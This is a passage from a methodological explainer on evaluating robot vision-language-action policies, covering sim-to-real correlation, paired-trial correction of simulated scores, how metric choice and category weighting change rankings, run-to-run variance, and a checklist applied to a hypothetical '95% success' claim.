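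Agreement between simulated and real results also depends on what is changed in the test. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with real trials of five policies on nine tabletop tasks. The table gives the rank correlation between the policies' simulated and real results.

| Simulator | Vision | Layout | Language | New objects | Average |
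|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | not tested | 0.40 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

VLA-Arena's ranking of the policies matched the ranking from real rollouts perfectly under new wording but no better than chance under visual changes, so agreement on one factor is poor evidence of agreement on another. The individual figures are uncertain because there were only five real rollouts for each policy, task and type of change, and because two unrelated rankings of five policies reach a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

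Fine-tuning the policies on a little data from REALM raised its average correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. But that data came from the same distribution as the simulated test, so fine-tuning also made the test less out-of-distribution.

*H2RBench* (2026) compared only four methods on each task, too few for a stable ranking, so it pooled 16 method–task pairs. But if some tasks are easy both in simulation and in reality, the pooled correlation can be high even when the simulator ranks the methods wrongly on every task.

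A safer approach is to use real trials to correct the simulated score. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) does this with pairs of real and simulated trials that start from the same conditions. In its simplest form, the estimate is

real success ≈ average of many simulated trials + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

Suppose a policy succeeds in 60% of 1,000 simulated trials, and in 50 trials run both in reality and in simulation, it succeeds 74% of the time in reality and 62% in simulation. Adding the 12-point difference to 60% gives an estimate of 72%. The estimate's precision depends on how well the simulator predicts the outcomes of individual trials, and it may predict them poorly even if policies' average success rates in simulation and reality are highly correlated. When real and simulated success rates are about equal, this simple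 estimate is more precise than the real trials alone only if the correlation between paired outcomes is above 0.5. In the method's low-correlation experiment, the simulated trials added no precision.

### How the summary changes the verdict

With the same rollouts, different summaries can favour different policies. Chen and colleagues' results for two policies on LIBERO-MOR are an example:

| Policy | Clean | Perturbed | Drop | Share retained |
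|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 48.6% | 43.9 points | 52.6% |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 39.7% | 39.3 points | 50.2% |

UniVLA lost fewer points, but OpenVLA-OFT kept a larger share of its success and succeeded more often under perturbation. Someone choosing a policy to use under these perturbations should look first at the perturbed success rate. The drop and the ratio measure sensitivity to change, and a policy that rarely succeeds even without perturbation can drop by only a few points. Publishing the clean and perturbed rates lets readers calculate both the drop and the ratio.

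Averages also depend on how many tests each category contains. UniVLA is weakest on LIBERO-MOR's ten vision perturbations, where it retains 39.5%, compared with about 59% on the other twelve perturbations. Weighting the five categories equally would raise its overall figure from 50% to at least 55%.

Ma and colleagues point out that LIBERO-Plus's overall score counts every variant equally, so factors with more variants get more weight. If the seven factors are weighted equally instead, JAM loses its one-point lead over ABot-M0 and both score 81.2%. Neither weighting is correct in general, which is another reason to publish the full profile of scores.

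The number of training runs matters as well as the number of trials. Let σ be the standard deviation of the true success rate between training runs. With k runs and m trials of each, the standard error of the average is about

√(σ²/k + p(1 − p)/km)

Suppose the success rate p is 80% and its standard deviation σ between training runs is 5 points. Running 1,000 trials on one trained model estimates the training method's average success rate with a standard error of 5.2 points. Splitting the same total across five models, with 200 trials each, reduces the standard error to 2.6 points. Running all 1,000 trials on one model is better for deciding whether to deploy that model, since variation between runs is then irrelevant. For a claim about the training method, more trials of one model soon stop helping because they don't reduce the error from variation between runs.

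### A checklist for claims of generalisation

The questions are in this order because a bad answer to an early one can make the later ones pointless.

1. What exactly is the claim? It should specify the ability, the shift and whether it concerns one model or a training method. An evaluation card covers the first two.
2. What did the model train on, including pretraining, and did anyone search that data for the test items and close equivalents?
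3. Did anything change besides the intended factor, including the correct answer?
4. Could a model pass by using a shortcut or ignoring an input? Look for a control in which the correct answer changes.
5. What is the score without the shift, under the same conditions?
6. How many independent trials, tasks and training runs were there, and how wide is the interval?
7. Did the researchers fix the number of trials and choose the model before seeing the test results?
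8. Are the separate scores available, or only an average?
9. If the test was simulated, how well has that simulator predicted real results for this kind of change?

Suppose a company announces that its household robot achieves "95% success on unseen tasks". Its technical note reports 38 successes in 40 real rollouts, five on each of eight tasks, in the kitchen where the company recorded the training demonstrations. Each task pairs a familiar object with a familiar place that the demonstrations never paired, such as putting a cup in the sink. No other object or place was within reach. The company trained one model, chosen before the test. A rival's policy succeeded in 34 of 40 rollouts from different starting positions.

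| Conclusion | Does it survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model usually completes these eight tasks in this kitchen | yes | the 95% interval is about 83% to 99% |
| It completes each of the eight reliably | no | even five successes in five are compatible with a true rate of 57% |
| It can combine familiar objects and places | only weakly | moving whatever is within reach to the only available place would also work, and nobody searched the pretraining data |
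| It follows instructions | no | the scene revealed the task |
| It would succeed in 95% of all unseen tasks | no | the company chose the eight tasks, and 40 rollouts are not 40 tasks |
| It works in other homes | no | the kitchen was the same |
| It is better than the rival's policy | no | Fisher's test gives p = 0.26, and the starting positions differed |
| The training method produces models that generalise | no | there was only one training run |

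The easiest useful addition would be to put two objects and two places within the robot's reach and give each of the four possible instructions from the same starting arrangement. A robot that ignored its instructions would then succeed in about a quarter of its attempts.
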